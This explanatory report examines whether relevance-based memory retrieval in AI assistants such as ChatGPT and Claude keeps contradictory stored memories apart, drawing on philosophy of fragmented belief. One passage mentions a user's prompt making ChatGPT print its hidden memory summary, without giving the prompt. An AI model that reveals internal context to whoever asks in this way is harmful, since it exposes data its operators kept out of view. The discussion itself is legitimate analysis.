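# Whether relevance-based memory retrieval keeps an AI assistant's conflicting memories apart

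## How a stored memory reaches a model, and what counts as a conflict

An AI assistant with long-term memory keeps records about its user and uses them in later conversations. The assistant may be a chatbot such as ChatGPT or an agent, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions. Its memories can include facts about the user, preferences, summaries of old chats, or promises the assistant made. After long use, there may be more memories than the software can pass to the model at once, so many assistants load only those that seem relevant to the current request, often favouring recent ones.

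Stored memories can come to conflict because people move house, get injured and change their minds. In June 2026, as it began replacing ChatGPT's older system of saved memories, OpenAI admitted in an FAQ that those memories could contradict one another. The FAQ, quoted by the technology site Thurrott (2026), gave the example of "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle." OpenAI's current help page no longer carries the example, but its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) for June 4 confirm the problem, listing fewer "stale or contradictory saved memories" among the new system's benefits.

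Suppose an assistant has stored both of those memories. When the user asks for a training plan, the software might load only the marathon memory, and when the user asks about swelling, only the ankle memory. Each reply would be reasonable given the memory the model received, and the software might never load the two together. This report is about whether, and how often, selecting memories by relevance keeps conflicting ones apart in this way.

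### From a remark to a record

If the runner mentions the marathon in March while asking for advice about shoes, the model can use the remark for the rest of that conversation. Afterwards the remark is lost unless the software saves it, because chatting with a language model does not change the model itself. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT saves a memory when the user asks it to remember something, and it can also save details automatically as useful context. Automatic saving seems to be much more common. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them automatically. The margin is wide, though the study covered few users and came out before the June 2026 change.

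The saved record may paraphrase what the user said ("User is training for a marathon") or generalise from something they said once, but it is rarely a transcript. In Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), a reporter describes once asking for a vegetarian meal plan without lentils, and ChatGPT has since remembered a dislike of lentils. Zannettou judged that 84% of the entries were grounded directly in what the user had told ChatGPT and the other 16% were not. A conflict can therefore be between a user's own statement and something the system merely inferred.

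The memory store is the collection of records that outlast a conversation. Some records are commitments, which are statements meant to constrain later answers or actions. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the post that introduced the new system, gives two examples, "I'm vegetarian" and "don't bring up Stan again". The marathon record is also a commitment, because it should shape any exercise plan the assistant writes. But a commitment can constrain a reply only if it reaches the model.

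### From the store to the context

The context is the text that a language model receives when it produces one reply. It usually contains standing instructions, the conversation so far, and any memories the software has added. AI Engineer's *Agent memory* states, "Saving information does not make it visible to the model." The software has to find the record and insert it into the context, and it may not search at all. ChatGPT, for example, searches a user's history only when that seems likely to improve the response.

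When an assistant fails to produce a saved memory, the user cannot tell whether the record has disappeared or is still stored but no longer reaches the model. On OpenAI's community forum, chiemi_baba reported in *How Does ChatGPT Decide Which Memories to Retrieve?* that ChatGPT could still sometimes produce memories saved in February 2026 but not others from July 2025. One user's experience does not establish which had happened to the older memories.

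Matching words is not enough to find the memories relevant to a request. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once said they like Thai food and later asks, "What should I have for lunch?" The question does not mention Thai food or any other kind. The software therefore needs to measure how close two texts are in subject, which it usually does with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. It is produced by a neural network that has learned from large amounts of writing to give similar lists to texts on similar subjects. The software computes an embedding for each memory, normally when it saves the memory, and another for each new request.

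It then compares the two lists. If we treat each list as an arrow in space, cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows point the same way. For a request *q* and a memory *m*,

cos(*q*, *m*) = (*q* · *m*) / (|*q*| |*m*|)

where *q* · *m* is the sum of the products of matching entries and the bars stand for the length of an arrow. The result is 1 when the arrows point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

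Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, and people can seldom say what any single entry stands for. A toy version with two entries is enough to show the mechanism. Let the first entry stand for exercise and the second for medical matters, and let the store hold three memories:

| Memory | Embedding | Similarity to "Plan my runs for next week" (1, 0) | Similarity to "What can I take for the swelling?" (0, 1) |
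|---|---|---|---|
| Training for a marathon | (4, 3) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Sprained ankle | (3, 4) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Allergic to penicillin | (0, 5) | 0 | 1 |

Under top-k retrieval, the software loads the *k* highest-scoring memories. With *k* = 1, it loads only the marathon memory for the running plan request, and the model schedules long runs for someone with a sprained ankle. With *k* = 2, it loads both the marathon and ankle memories for the same request. This is co-retrieval, which means that both sides of a conflict are in one context. For the question about swelling, *k* = 2 instead loads the allergy and ankle memories, but not the marathon memory.

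Many systems also use recency weighting, which adds to a memory's score according to how recently the software wrote or used it. If the ankle memory is newer and gains 0.3, it scores 0.9 for the running plan and ranks above the marathon memory. With a single slot, the two memories still stay apart, but the model now receives the ankle memory instead of the marathon one.

So even in this tiny store, whether the two memories are retrieved together depends on the wording of the request, the value of *k* and the scoring rule. The formula measures how close texts are in subject and does not test whether two statements agree.

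### Kinds of conflict

A conflict pair is two stored memories that cannot both be true, or cannot both guide action, at the same time. The second condition covers cases like the marathon and the ankle. A user can sprain an ankle while training for a marathon, so both memories can be true, but no sensible plan for next week can follow the training schedule and also allow for the injury. This conflict is temporary, because the ankle will probably heal in a couple of months.

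The easiest conflicts to spot are explicit corrections, such as "I moved out of Seattle" from a user whose record gives Seattle as home. Anyone who reads the newer statement alone can tell that an older record is out of date. But if the software paraphrases the correction as "User lives in Portland", a reader can no longer tell this from the new record alone.

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, deliberately set such cases aside. Their benchmark, a standard set of test problems, consists of 400 scenarios in which a later remark undermines an earlier one without saying so. They call this an implicit conflict and give it two conditions. The first is that the new message, combined with background knowledge, rules out something that an older message supported. In their notation,

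*m*ₙ ⊨_K ¬*v*ₒ(*a*)

where *m*ₙ is the new message, K is background knowledge, *a* is some attribute of the user, such as home city, and *v*ₒ(*a*) is the old value of that attribute. The other condition is that nobody has explicitly withdrawn the old value. Phrases such as "I no longer" or "actually, I now" would disqualify a scenario.

Chao and colleagues distinguish two types within this class. In a same-attribute conflict, the two messages imply incompatible values for the same thing. For example, a user who gave Seattle as home later talks about getting the utilities connected at a new Portland apartment. In a propagated conflict, the messages are about different things, and one undermines the other only when combined with background knowledge. In their example, a user who enjoys cycling to work every day breaks a leg playing basketball months later. The message about the injury does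 not mention bicycles, but it should change the answer when the user next asks for help with the commute. The example of the marathon and the ankle is also a propagated conflict.

The border between the types is less sharp than the definitions suggest. One of the benchmark's propagated examples concerns a user who has got used to life in Portland and later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by dry heat. The scorpion is a clue to where the user now lives, and so is a set of utilities in Portland. The clues differ in how much inference they require, so it seems better to place conflicts on a scale than to divide them into two types. The scale matters a good deal for retrieval, because a remark about scorpions is less similar in subject to a remark about city life than one home address is to another.

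Other pairs of memories only look contradictory. *MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark for memory systems, describes a user who prefers coffee in the morning and milk in the evening. Both preferences are true and neither replaces the other, so deleting either would be a mistake, but only the coffee preference applies to an order at eight in the morning. Selective loading could help here if the software reliably picked the preference whose condition fits the request. If the saved records have lost their conditions and read "prefers coffee" and "prefers milk", they look just like a same-attribute conflict.

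Tao and colleagues also separate conflicts by which memory is correct. In what they call a dynamic conflict, the user's situation has changed, say through a new job, and the newer memory is correct. In a static conflict, someone correctly states a fixed fact, such as a birthplace, and a later session contains a false version of it, so the older memory is correct. Both can be same-attribute conflicts, but a rule that favours recent memories helps with the new job and does harm with the birthplace.

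### The hypothesis and what would count against it

The idea that retrieval hides contradictions from an assistant is really three claims, and they can fail separately.

The separation claim is that retrieval rarely loads both members of a conflict pair. One way to test this is to take only pairs whose members are both in the store and calculate, of the requests that load at least one member, what share load both. This is fairer than counting every request, which would make co-retrieval look rare in any system because most requests have nothing to do with marathons or ankles. A high share would count against the claim, especially if it were high for requests where the conflict matters, like the running plan. It would also count against the claim if separation happened only at very small values of *k* that working systems do not use. It is quite possible for the claim to hold for one kind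 of conflict and fail for another.

The no-confrontation claim is that there is no confrontation without co-retrieval. Confrontation means that the system detects a conflict between two memories and then revises them, marks them or asks the user about them. Any other way of detecting a conflict would be evidence against the claim. One is a write-time check, in which the software compares a new memory with stored ones when it saves it. The conversation can also expose a conflict. When the runner types "I sprained my ankle yesterday", that sentence is already in the context, so if the software then loads the marathon memory, the model has both facts in its context even though only one came from the store. Users can also read their saved memories and correct them.

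The claim does not imply that a model will notice a conflict whenever both memories are loaded, and Chao and colleagues found that models often fail to. So a contradiction that survives for months in an assistant's store does not by itself support the hypothesis. Retrieval may have kept the two memories apart, or the model may have had both in its context many times and done nothing about it. OpenAI's admission about its old system shows that contradictory memories built up in a real product, but not which of these happened.

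Finally, the persistence claim is that the inconsistency can therefore last indefinitely. Rare co-retrieval is not enough to support this claim, because most conflicts would still be resolved eventually if the system corrected the store whenever it loaded both memories. For example, if each relevant request had an independent 5% chance of loading both, the chance of the conflict surviving 50 requests would be 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.

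However, the same request put to the same store normally gives the same ranking, so a user who always asks for training plans in much the same words may get the marathon memory alone every time. A conflict most plausibly persists when a user keeps making the same few kinds of request, or when the model detects the conflict but corrects only its reply and not the stored memories. Anything that reliably limits how long a conflict lasts would be evidence against the claim that conflicts persist. Examples are records that expire and a background process that rewrites old memories, which ChatGPT now has. Some conflicts also end without any change to the software or the store. Once the ankle heals, the marathon memory is accurate again and the record of the sprain is out of date.

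## Why beliefs that are never recalled together can stay inconsistent

The idea that people can hold contradictory beliefs because those beliefs never come to mind together is much older than AI assistants. The usual example comes from the philosopher David Lewis's 1982 article "Logic for Equivocators". Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton, New Jersey, ran roughly east to west, that the railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but not all three.

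Egan, in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes how such a person might behave. Asked which way is north, Lewis points across the street when he is on Nassau Street and along the tracks when he is on the train. In both places he says that the street and the tracks are parallel. He acts as if he had two maps, one with the street and the railway both running east to west, and one with both running north to south. He never acts as if he believed in an impossible town.

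Lewis concluded that his beliefs were fragmented. He wrote of the whole body of them, "It appears now as one consistent corpus, now as another." A fragment is a set of beliefs that someone uses in some situations and not in others. Lewis left open whether fragments stay apart because of how the mind stores beliefs or because of how it uses them. The difference matters for the assistant with the marathon and ankle memories, because it keeps both in one store and separates them only when it uses them.

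Robert Stalnaker applied the same idea to action in his 1984 book *Inquiry*. He argued that each thing a person does can be sensible in light of some coherent picture of the world, "even if there is no single conception of the way things are" behind all of it. Similarly, the running plan and the advice about swelling each make sense in light of a different picture.

### Too many beliefs to compare

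A mind that compared all its beliefs with one another would not stay inconsistent, but Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, argued that no normal human mind can do this. To be sure that a new belief is consistent with the others, a person would have to check it against every subset of them, and people have far too many beliefs and too little time to do that.

A store of *n* memories contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so checking every pair in a store of 2,000 memories would take 1,999,000 comparisons. If a language model took one second for each comparison and made them one at a time, it would need about 23 days. That is slow but possible, and the assistant could spread out the work by comparing each new memory with all the old ones when it is added.

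However, comparing pairs would not have helped Lewis, because any two of his beliefs are consistent. An assistant could easily store three memories that conflict in the same way. For example, a user might refuse to fly, have to stay in Los Angeles until Wednesday night, and have a meeting in Boston on Thursday morning. The user could manage any two of these, but not all three. With 2,000 memories there are 1,331,334,000 groups of three, and checking them at one second each would take about 42 years.

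Testing the whole store at once avoids testing each group separately, but it can be even harder. In the worst case, testing 100 true-or-false claims means checking 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, which would take about 40 thousand trillion years at a million combinations a second. Shortcuts exist for many practical cases, but no known method is fast in every case.

The argument that checking consistency is intractable is weaker for an assistant than for a person. It rules out guaranteeing that the whole store is consistent, but software can still compare pairs of memories, and many of the conflicts that matter most to users, such as two different home cities, are between pairs. If the software never makes those comparisons, the reason is the computation required or the way it was designed.

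Cherniak also explains how people manage without exhaustive checks. In the model of memory he adopts, short-term memory holds about six items, and only beliefs in short-term memory can affect action or be compared with one another. All other beliefs stay inactive in long-term memory. To find the right beliefs quickly, a person has to file them by subject and search only the files that look relevant. As a result, people tend to miss contradictions between beliefs in different files. Large files take too long to search, but small ones are more likely to leave out something important. Choosing *k* in top-k retrieval involves much the same trade-off.

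One of Cherniak's examples is a man called Smith who wants to know whether a gasoline tank is empty, so he holds a lit match near the opening to see inside. Smith knows that flames ignite gasoline and that his match has a flame. But he is looking for light, so he recalls what he knows about matches under "means of illumination", while the fact he needs is stored under "means of ignition". The running plan that ignores the ankle goes wrong in a similar way.

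### A table of what is available when

A list of a person's beliefs is not enough to predict what they will do if different information guides them in different situations. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, propose an access table instead. Each row pairs a kind of situation in which the person has to answer or act with the information they can use immediately in that situation. We then predict what the person will do in a situation from the information in its row.

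In one example from the literature, Jack's neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks Jack who lives in 23-H, he gets stuck. If they ask how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he answers at once that she is the person in 23-H. He knows the same fact in both cases, but only the second question prompts him to recall it.

An access table is even more useful when its rows conflict. In another example, a witness to a crime confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist draw a fat man with no beard. The table records which belief the witness uses for each task. Saying only that the witness believes both things would not distinguish this witness from a second one who picked beardless men and described a bearded one, even though the two would behave quite differently.

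The same can be done for an assistant whose store holds only the marathon and ankle memories, using the similarity scores from the toy example:

| Condition | Memory available | Reasonable reply given that memory |
|---|---|---|
| "Plan my runs for next week", with *k* = 1 | Training for a marathon | A schedule of long runs |
| "What can I take for the swelling?", with *k* = 1 | Sprained ankle | Advice on pain relief and rest |
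| "Plan my runs for next week", with *k* = 2 | Both | A lighter plan, or a question about the ankle |

In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021), each row contains a full set of probabilities. For a condition *c*, the function *P*꜀ gives the probability of each way things might be, and the agent should choose the option with the highest expected value according to *P*꜀. With only one row, this is ordinary decision theory.

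They also had to decide how much logic to demand of such an agent. It seems reasonable to ask that people respect obvious implications, so that nobody thinks "it is sunny and windy" more likely than "it is sunny". But obvious steps add up. If A₁ obviously implies A₂, A₂ obviously implies A₃, and so on, an agent with a single set of probabilities *q* that respects each step must have

*q*(A₁) ≤ *q*(A₂) ≤ … ≤ *q*(Aₙ)

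and therefore respects the implication from A₁ to Aₙ as well, even if seeing it takes a long proof. Anyone who met the modest demand everywhere would have to respect the conclusion of every proof built from such steps.

Elga and Rayo's solution is to make the demand local. It applies only to sentences that are salient in a given condition, meaning that the agent is attending to them. In their simple version, if A and B are salient in *c*, then

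*P*꜀(¬A) = 1 − *P*꜀(A)

*P*꜀(A ∨ B) = *P*꜀(A) + *P*꜀(B) − *P*꜀(A & B)

and "A and B" can never be more probable than A or B alone. For example, if an agent is attending to "the user lives in Seattle" and gives it a probability of 0.9, it must give "the user does not live in Seattle" 0.1. The agent does not have to work out such connections in advance for sentences it is not attending to.

"The user is training for a marathon" and "the user has a sprained ankle" can both have a probability of 1 without breaking any of these rules. The clash also depends on background knowledge that the agent may not be attending to, so even a logically competent agent that loads both memories may not see a propagated conflict. The rules are also a standard for rational agents, and nothing in a memory system forces a language model to meet them.

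In Elga and Rayo's model of learning, when an agent works out a piece of logic in one condition, every row of its table takes the new information into account from then on. They call this a toy model, and it assumes perfect memory. By contrast, if a typical assistant spots a conflict while writing a running plan, its other replies can take that conflict into account only if the software saves it.

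### An experiment on what people have in mind

Sommer and Lombrozo (2025), in *Do Whales Have Hair?*, tested whether people contradict themselves less when the relevant facts are fresh in their minds. They required three things as evidence that a person held inconsistent beliefs at the same time. The person had no chance to learn anything new between answers, the answers were real beliefs and not guesses, and the person admitted the inconsistency.

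For the first study, the researchers wrote four sets of three questions. One set was "Do whales have hair?", "Are whales mammals?" and "Do all mammals have hair?" Someone who answers no, yes and yes has contradicted themselves, although any two of the answers are compatible, as with Lewis's beliefs. In the "opaque" order, people had to say whether whales have hair before anything had reminded them about mammals. In the "transparent" order, they answered that question last, just after the other two.

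Each participant answered one set in one order. To discourage guessing, every question offered "I don't know", and the researchers never counted a set containing that answer as inconsistent. Participants then saw all three questions together with their answers and could say which they wanted to change. The researchers excluded 49 people who failed attention checks, leaving 500.

In the opaque order, 20.5% of participants gave inconsistent answers and 23% chose to revise an answer, compared with 8% and 10.7% in the transparent order. People whose answers were inconsistent were significantly more likely to revise. Of everyone who revised, 69.9% picked an answer that was responsible for an inconsistency. This shows that people usually found the right place to make a correction, but the researchers did not ask for the new answer, so we don't know whether the correction was right.

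These results could also mean that people had consistent beliefs all along but changed their minds about what a question meant. To see how common this was, Sommer and Lombrozo ran a second study with 274 people, who each answered one set of the original kind and one deliberately ambiguous set, both in the opaque order. One ambiguous set asked whether all ducks lay eggs, whether male ducks lay eggs, and whether male ducks are ducks. Many people take the first question to be about kinds of duck, and then the second makes them think about the ducks' sex.

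The ambiguous sets produced more inconsistent answers than the original kind, 37.7% against 21.9%. Among people who answered an ambiguous set inconsistently, 87% attributed the inconsistency to how they had interpreted the question and 8% to their own answers. Among those who answered an original set inconsistently, 56% attributed it to their interpretation and 42% to their answers.

Ambiguity explains some of the inconsistency in the original sets, perhaps more than half, but probably not all. On the strictest count, 8% of participants in the second study gave inconsistent answers, chose to revise them and said their own answers had been at fault. Sommer and Lombrozo call this a highly conservative estimate. For these questions, which were chosen to produce inconsistent answers, the true figure may well lie between 8% and 21.9%.

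The experiment supports the idea that contradictions survive when people do not think of the relevant facts together. Showing people those facts did not always prevent contradictions, as 8% still contradicted themselves in the transparent order.

### Stored apart, or just not recalled together

Lewis had suggested that either storage or use might keep beliefs apart. In *The Fragmentation of Belief*, Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) argue for storage. On their theory, the mind keeps beliefs in separate fragments, which it can access independently and often labels by where the person learned the information. If one fragment contains both a belief and its denial, the mind automatically tries to resolve the contradiction, but it need not do so if the two are in different fragments.

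Inconsistent beliefs usually stay apart because of a principle that Bendaña and Mandelbaum call "let sleeping dogs lie". The mind searches for a fragment with a suitable heading, stops when it finds one, and leaves the rest closed. If no heading fits, it is likely to turn to a fragment it used recently, which is a little like recency weighting. When a reminder opens two inconsistent fragments together, they merge, and the mind deletes or sets aside the weaker belief. Bendaña and Mandelbaum admit that this last part is speculative.

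Participants in a 1994 experiment by Johnson and Seifert were in much the same position as an assistant that has stored both a fact and its correction. They read thirteen messages about a warehouse fire. The fifth said that the room where the fire started had contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and for some participants the next message withdrew this. Of those who saw the correction, 90% still referred to the paint or gas when they later answered questions about the fire. More than 90% of the group that got the immediate correction remembered it when asked. Questions about causes brought back the original claim even in people who could recall the correction when asked about it.

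The whale experiment tested a simpler explanation that Sommer and colleagues had proposed in 2023. In their view, any large body of unchecked beliefs will probably contain contradictions, so inconsistency does not need compartments or any other special cause. They argue that consistency does need explaining, and suggest that people achieve it piecemeal, among beliefs that happen to be accessible at the same time.

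Sommer and Lombrozo think their results are hard to explain with compartments. If fragments are organised by topic, beliefs about whales, mammals and hair should all be in the same one, and the mind should already have fixed the contradiction. If every statement has its own fragment, the idea of fragments no longer explains anything. They accept that theories of fragmentation may not yet be precise enough to make predictions about their questions. Bendaña and Mandelbaum could also reply that their fragments depend largely on where people learn things, and that few people learn about whale hair and the definition of a mammal in the same place.

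Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, doubts that fragments exist. In his version of Lewis's example, a man called Magellan has three inconsistent beliefs about Apple Street and Banana Street but has never thought of all three at once. Norby argues that ordinary facts about recall are enough to explain this. Recall depends on cues, so someone who cannot name the capital of Oregon may remember it when they see "Sal_". Two beliefs in the same memory system can respond to different cues without any boundary between them.

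Norby also argues that the theory explains almost nothing. It predicts that a belief will guide a person's behaviour when its fragment is active, but this is true by definition if "active" only means "guiding behaviour". And if psychologists discover which cues bring back which beliefs, they can explain the behaviour without mentioning fragments.

Elga and Rayo reply that an access table is meant to identify patterns in behaviour, not to describe the mechanisms of the mind. Its conditions therefore have to be specific enough to capture what a person would do but broad enough to be systematic. The condition "when someone gives Jack an apartment number and asks for a name" covers many occasions, whereas a table with a separate row for each occasion would just list his behaviour. Bendaña and Mandelbaum instead answer the charge by making claims about mental mechanisms that experiments could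 refute. Egan takes the danger of triviality seriously and considers the right constraints on fragments an urgent open question.

The charge of triviality has much less force for an assistant, because the scoring formula and the value of *k* determine in advance which memories a request will load, and a developer can check the logs to see whether those memories were loaded. But this also supports Norby's main point, because the explanation comes from the retrieval rule, and a "fragment" of an assistant's memory is just a convenient name for the memories that a certain kind of request tends to load.

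A single store with selective retrieval therefore seems closer to Sommer and colleagues' account than to real compartments. In the toy store with *k* = 2, the ankle memory is retrieved with the marathon memory for one request and with the penicillin allergy for the next. The software has no fixed group of memories that it keeps consistent with one another.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum say in a footnote that having one database but being able to reach only half of it is not importantly different from having two databases and using one at a time. The comparison is fair for an assistant whose user makes the same two kinds of request for years, but it is less apt if the requests vary.

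Both theories also assume that people tend to notice a contradiction once both sides of it are in mind. Cherniak argues that this is necessary for having beliefs at all. Stored beliefs are inert, he says, so a person can put them in order only in short-term memory, and a creature that was no better at finding inconsistencies there than among its stored beliefs could not stay rational enough to count as a believer. But it is risky to extend the assumption to language models, which Chao and colleagues found often miss a conflict even when both memories are in the context.

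## How assistants in use today choose what to load

Retrieval can keep two memories apart only if the assistant leaves some memories out of the context. If the software loads everything it has stored into every context, the marathon and ankle memories always appear together, and any conflict that remains is not a failure of retrieval. Most large consumer assistants load some information about the user into many or all conversations and search for more when a request seems to call for it. Their makers give only vague descriptions of which information is loaded routinely and which is retrieved by search.

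| Assistant | Stored | In every context | Searched on demand | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, saved memories (from 2024) | A list of short notes | Probably the whole list at first | Probably nothing at first | How ChatGPT has ranked the notes since October 2025 |
| ChatGPT, improved memory (from June 2026) | A profile written from past chats, and the chats themselves | Probably at least part of the profile | Past chats, files, connected apps | How much of the profile each reply receives |
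| Claude | Short topic files and past chats | Unclear | Past chats | Whether every topic file loads or only some |
| Gemini | Saved instructions, past chats, data from Google apps | Unclear | Past chats, emails, photos and other app data | How Gemini ranks what it finds |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Saved memories, details inferred from chats, custom instructions | Unclear | Unclear | The whole method of selection |

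### ChatGPT's list of notes

OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024 and launched it that April. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) describes a user who mentions that their toddler loves jellyfish. When the user later wants a birthday card for her, ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat. OpenAI explained in 2026 that ChatGPT saved such details only during a conversation and relied on strong cues to do so. Zannettou's figures suggest that the cue was seldom an explicit request to remember something.

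ChatGPT probably loaded the whole list of saved memories every time. OpenAI advises people to use saved memories for anything they want ChatGPT to "always keep in mind", and until October 2025 the list could fill up, which makes sense if all of it had to fit into the context. If ChatGPT did load the whole list, the original system could not have kept the memories about the marathon and the ankle apart. In the contradictions that OpenAI later admitted to, both statements would then have reached the model together in every chat, at least in the early years, and stayed on the list without being reconciled.

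OpenAI removed the limit in October 2025. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is smarter now that it's learned to forget* describes how ChatGPT manages the list itself and keeps some memories "top of mind", while users can move others up or down. In the forum thread that chiemi_baba started, another user later cited an OpenAI FAQ that gives two of the factors, recency and how often the user talks about a topic. Neither depends on the current request, so a ranking built only on them would favour the same memories whatever the user asked, and the memory of the ankle might never reach the model. The assistant's replies would then agree with one another, but the conflict would still be hidden.

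### From notes to a profile

In April 2025 ChatGPT also began to draw on past chats that had never produced a saved memory. *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025) reports that Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, found evidence that ChatGPT kept a detailed summary of earlier conversations and inserted it into the context of every new chat. The programmer Simon Willison had at first guessed that ChatGPT searched for relevant conversations.

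Willison used a prompt that made ChatGPT print the summary. It covered his home town, his work with databases and his fondness for pelicans, and often gave the months when he had discussed a subject. Such dates could help a model tell which of two conflicting statements is newer.

Willison had apparently already seen the summary affect a response. When he asked ChatGPT to dress his dog in a pelican costume, it added a large sign for Half Moon Bay, the California town where he is based. The sign seems to come from a memory that had little to do with the request. However, Willison had often talked to ChatGPT about the pelicans around Half Moon Bay, so a similarity search might have found the town too. Rehberger's investigation is therefore better evidence than the sign.

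OpenAI calls the process that writes such summaries "dreaming". It runs in the background, reads across many conversations and revises what ChatGPT remembers. The 2025 version supplemented the list of saved memories. The June 2026 version replaces the list for users who have it, although they can switch back. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, the result is a prose profile with categories such as work, hobbies and travel.

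The new version also edits memories as time passes. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. OpenAI tested this with prompts whose correct answer changes over time, such as a request for takeaway food from someone who has since flown home. The Decoder reports that the success rate rose from 52.2% for the 2025 system to 75.1% for the 2026 one. On a separate test of recalling facts about the user, the success rate rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026.

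The newest system still got about a quarter of the time-dependent prompts wrong. These scores measure only the final reply, so a failure could mean that the profile was out of date, that the software did not load the right part of it, or that the model had the right information and did not use it. A finished trip also differs somewhat from a contradiction, because a process with access to today's date can correct "going to Singapore in July" without finding another memory that conflicts with it.

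### Why a profile brings conflicting statements together

Top-k retrieval loads the marathon and ankle memories together only if a user asks something close enough to both. Writing a profile doesn't depend on a user's question. If the process reads both the March chat about the marathon and the June chat about the ankle, the model has both in its context and could write that the user was training for a marathon until a sprain in June.

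The model may miss the connection and put the marathon under hobbies and the ankle under health. If the whole profile is loaded for a later reply, the model still has both statements in its context, even if the user asks only for a running plan. The system therefore has two chances to notice the conflict, once when it writes the profile and again when it replies, whereas a search with a small *k* might retrieve only one of the statements.

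How good these opportunities are depends on details that OpenAI has not published, including how much the background process reads at a time. Someone who has used ChatGPT for years may have more chats than fit into a single context, so the process may have to select among them or work through them in batches. If each batch comes with the existing profile, the process would at least read about the sprain alongside whatever the profile already contains about the marathon. If the process instead searches for old chats on one subject at a time, the original problem of retrieval separating conflicting memories returns at an earlier stage.

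It is also unclear whether every reply in the 2026 system receives the whole profile, as Rehberger's findings suggested for 2025. OpenAI describes the memory summary that users can read as a high-level view of information ChatGPT "may use", and warns that it can omit less relevant details. Omissions can hide conflicts, because a sprain mentioned once is easier to leave out than a marathon mentioned every week. If the profile includes only the marathon, loading all of it will not tell the assistant about the sprain.

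The old chats also remain, and ChatGPT can still search them. A user's profile might correctly give Portland as home while a search for past restaurant tips brings back a conversation about Seattle. The search would then bring the conflicting memories together. Selecting "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to refer to the information but leaves the older statement in place.

### Claude's topic files

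Claude, Anthropic's assistant, originally started each conversation with nothing from earlier ones. *Claude Memory* (Willison, 2025) describes this design as of September 2025, based largely on reverse engineering by Shlok Khemani. The model had one tool for searching past conversations and another for listing recent ones, and the software wrote no summaries. An old statement could reach the model only if the model called a tool and the tool returned the chat containing it.

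This design is about as favourable to the separation claim as any could be. If a user asked for a running plan without mentioning earlier chats, Claude might have based it on neither the marathon nor the ankle. If the user asked to resume the marathon plan, Claude would probably have retrieved the marathon chat, but perhaps not the one about the ankle.

Anthropic soon added a summary of the user's chats, which it updated every 24 hours and supplied to every new conversation outside a project. This made Claude's memory similar to ChatGPT's 2025 design. Some business customers still have the summary, but Anthropic has moved other users to a system that saves individual topics while they chat. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes the topics as short files that users can read, edit and delete. On paid plans, the model can still search past chats.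 Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says these searches use retrieval-augmented generation, which finds relevant text and adds it to the context before the model replies.

Neither document explains whether Claude loads every topic file or only the ones that seem relevant. Anthropic promises that if a user corrects a company's old name in one file, "every conversation from then on gets it right". That would be true if all the files were always in the context, but also if the software loaded the company file only for conversations about the company, because nobody would notice it was missing from the others.

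If Claude loads all its memory files, a file about running and a file about injuries appear together in every conversation. If it loads only some, its memory resembles Cherniak's picture of beliefs filed by subject, in which people tend to miss contradictions between files. In that case, the change from one summary to many files could have made conflicting memories more likely to stay apart, even though the files are easier for a user to check.

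In the runner's case, the assistant might never save one of the conflicting memories. By default, Claude does not save sensitive topics, which Anthropic says include health. A sprained ankle probably counts, since Anthropic gives a gluten allergy as an example of something Claude will remember only after the user turns on the setting for sensitive topics. With the default settings, Claude might therefore save the marathon but not the ankle. Its topic files would then contain no contradiction, and raising *k* would change nothing, although a search of past chats might still find the sprain. In 2024, OpenAI was also steering ChatGPT away from saving health details unless users asked it to. OpenAI later gave a stored ankle sprain as an example, which suggests either that some users did ask or that the steering was fairly loose.

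### Projects separate memories on purpose

ChatGPT and Claude both let people group conversations into projects, and a project can have its own memory. Claude automatically gives each project a separate memory and summary, and a search inside a project covers only that project's chats. ChatGPT has offered project-only memory as an option since August 2025. According to OpenAI, when the option is on, ChatGPT does not use outside memories in the project or carry anything from the project into chats outside it.

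With a boundary of this kind, the memories an assistant can use depend on where the conversation takes place. Rewording the request or raising *k* will not bring in a memory from outside the project.

Suppose a user has a Claude project for a product launch, and the project's memory gives September as the deadline. In an ordinary chat, the user mentions that the launch has moved to November. Claude can save the new date for other ordinary chats, but it will still plan for September the next time the user opens the project. The conflict will last until the user repeats the news inside the project or edits the project's memory.

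Projects are thus much closer to Bendaña and Mandelbaum's separate fragments than ordinary retrieval is, because the groups of memories are fixed and the software can keep each one consistent without checking the others. Unlike mental fragments, projects exist because people want them. Before OpenAI introduced the option, Willison had asked for a way to learn woodworking from an assistant playing a pangolin without any of this affecting his other chats. The instructions "act as a pangolin" and "act as a professional" would conflict in a single store, but each is correct in its own project.

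Contradictions across projects are therefore not always failures of retrieval, and any estimate of how often conflict pairs stay apart should report them separately. Some will still be unwelcome, especially in Claude, where a person who creates a project just to keep files tidy also gets a separate memory.

According to OpenAI, a locked chat in ChatGPT can use regular memory, but new messages in it do not affect regular chats. If the user reports the sprain in a locked chat, the model may see both the marathon and the sprain there, but regular chats will still have only the marathon.

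### Gemini and Microsoft Copilot

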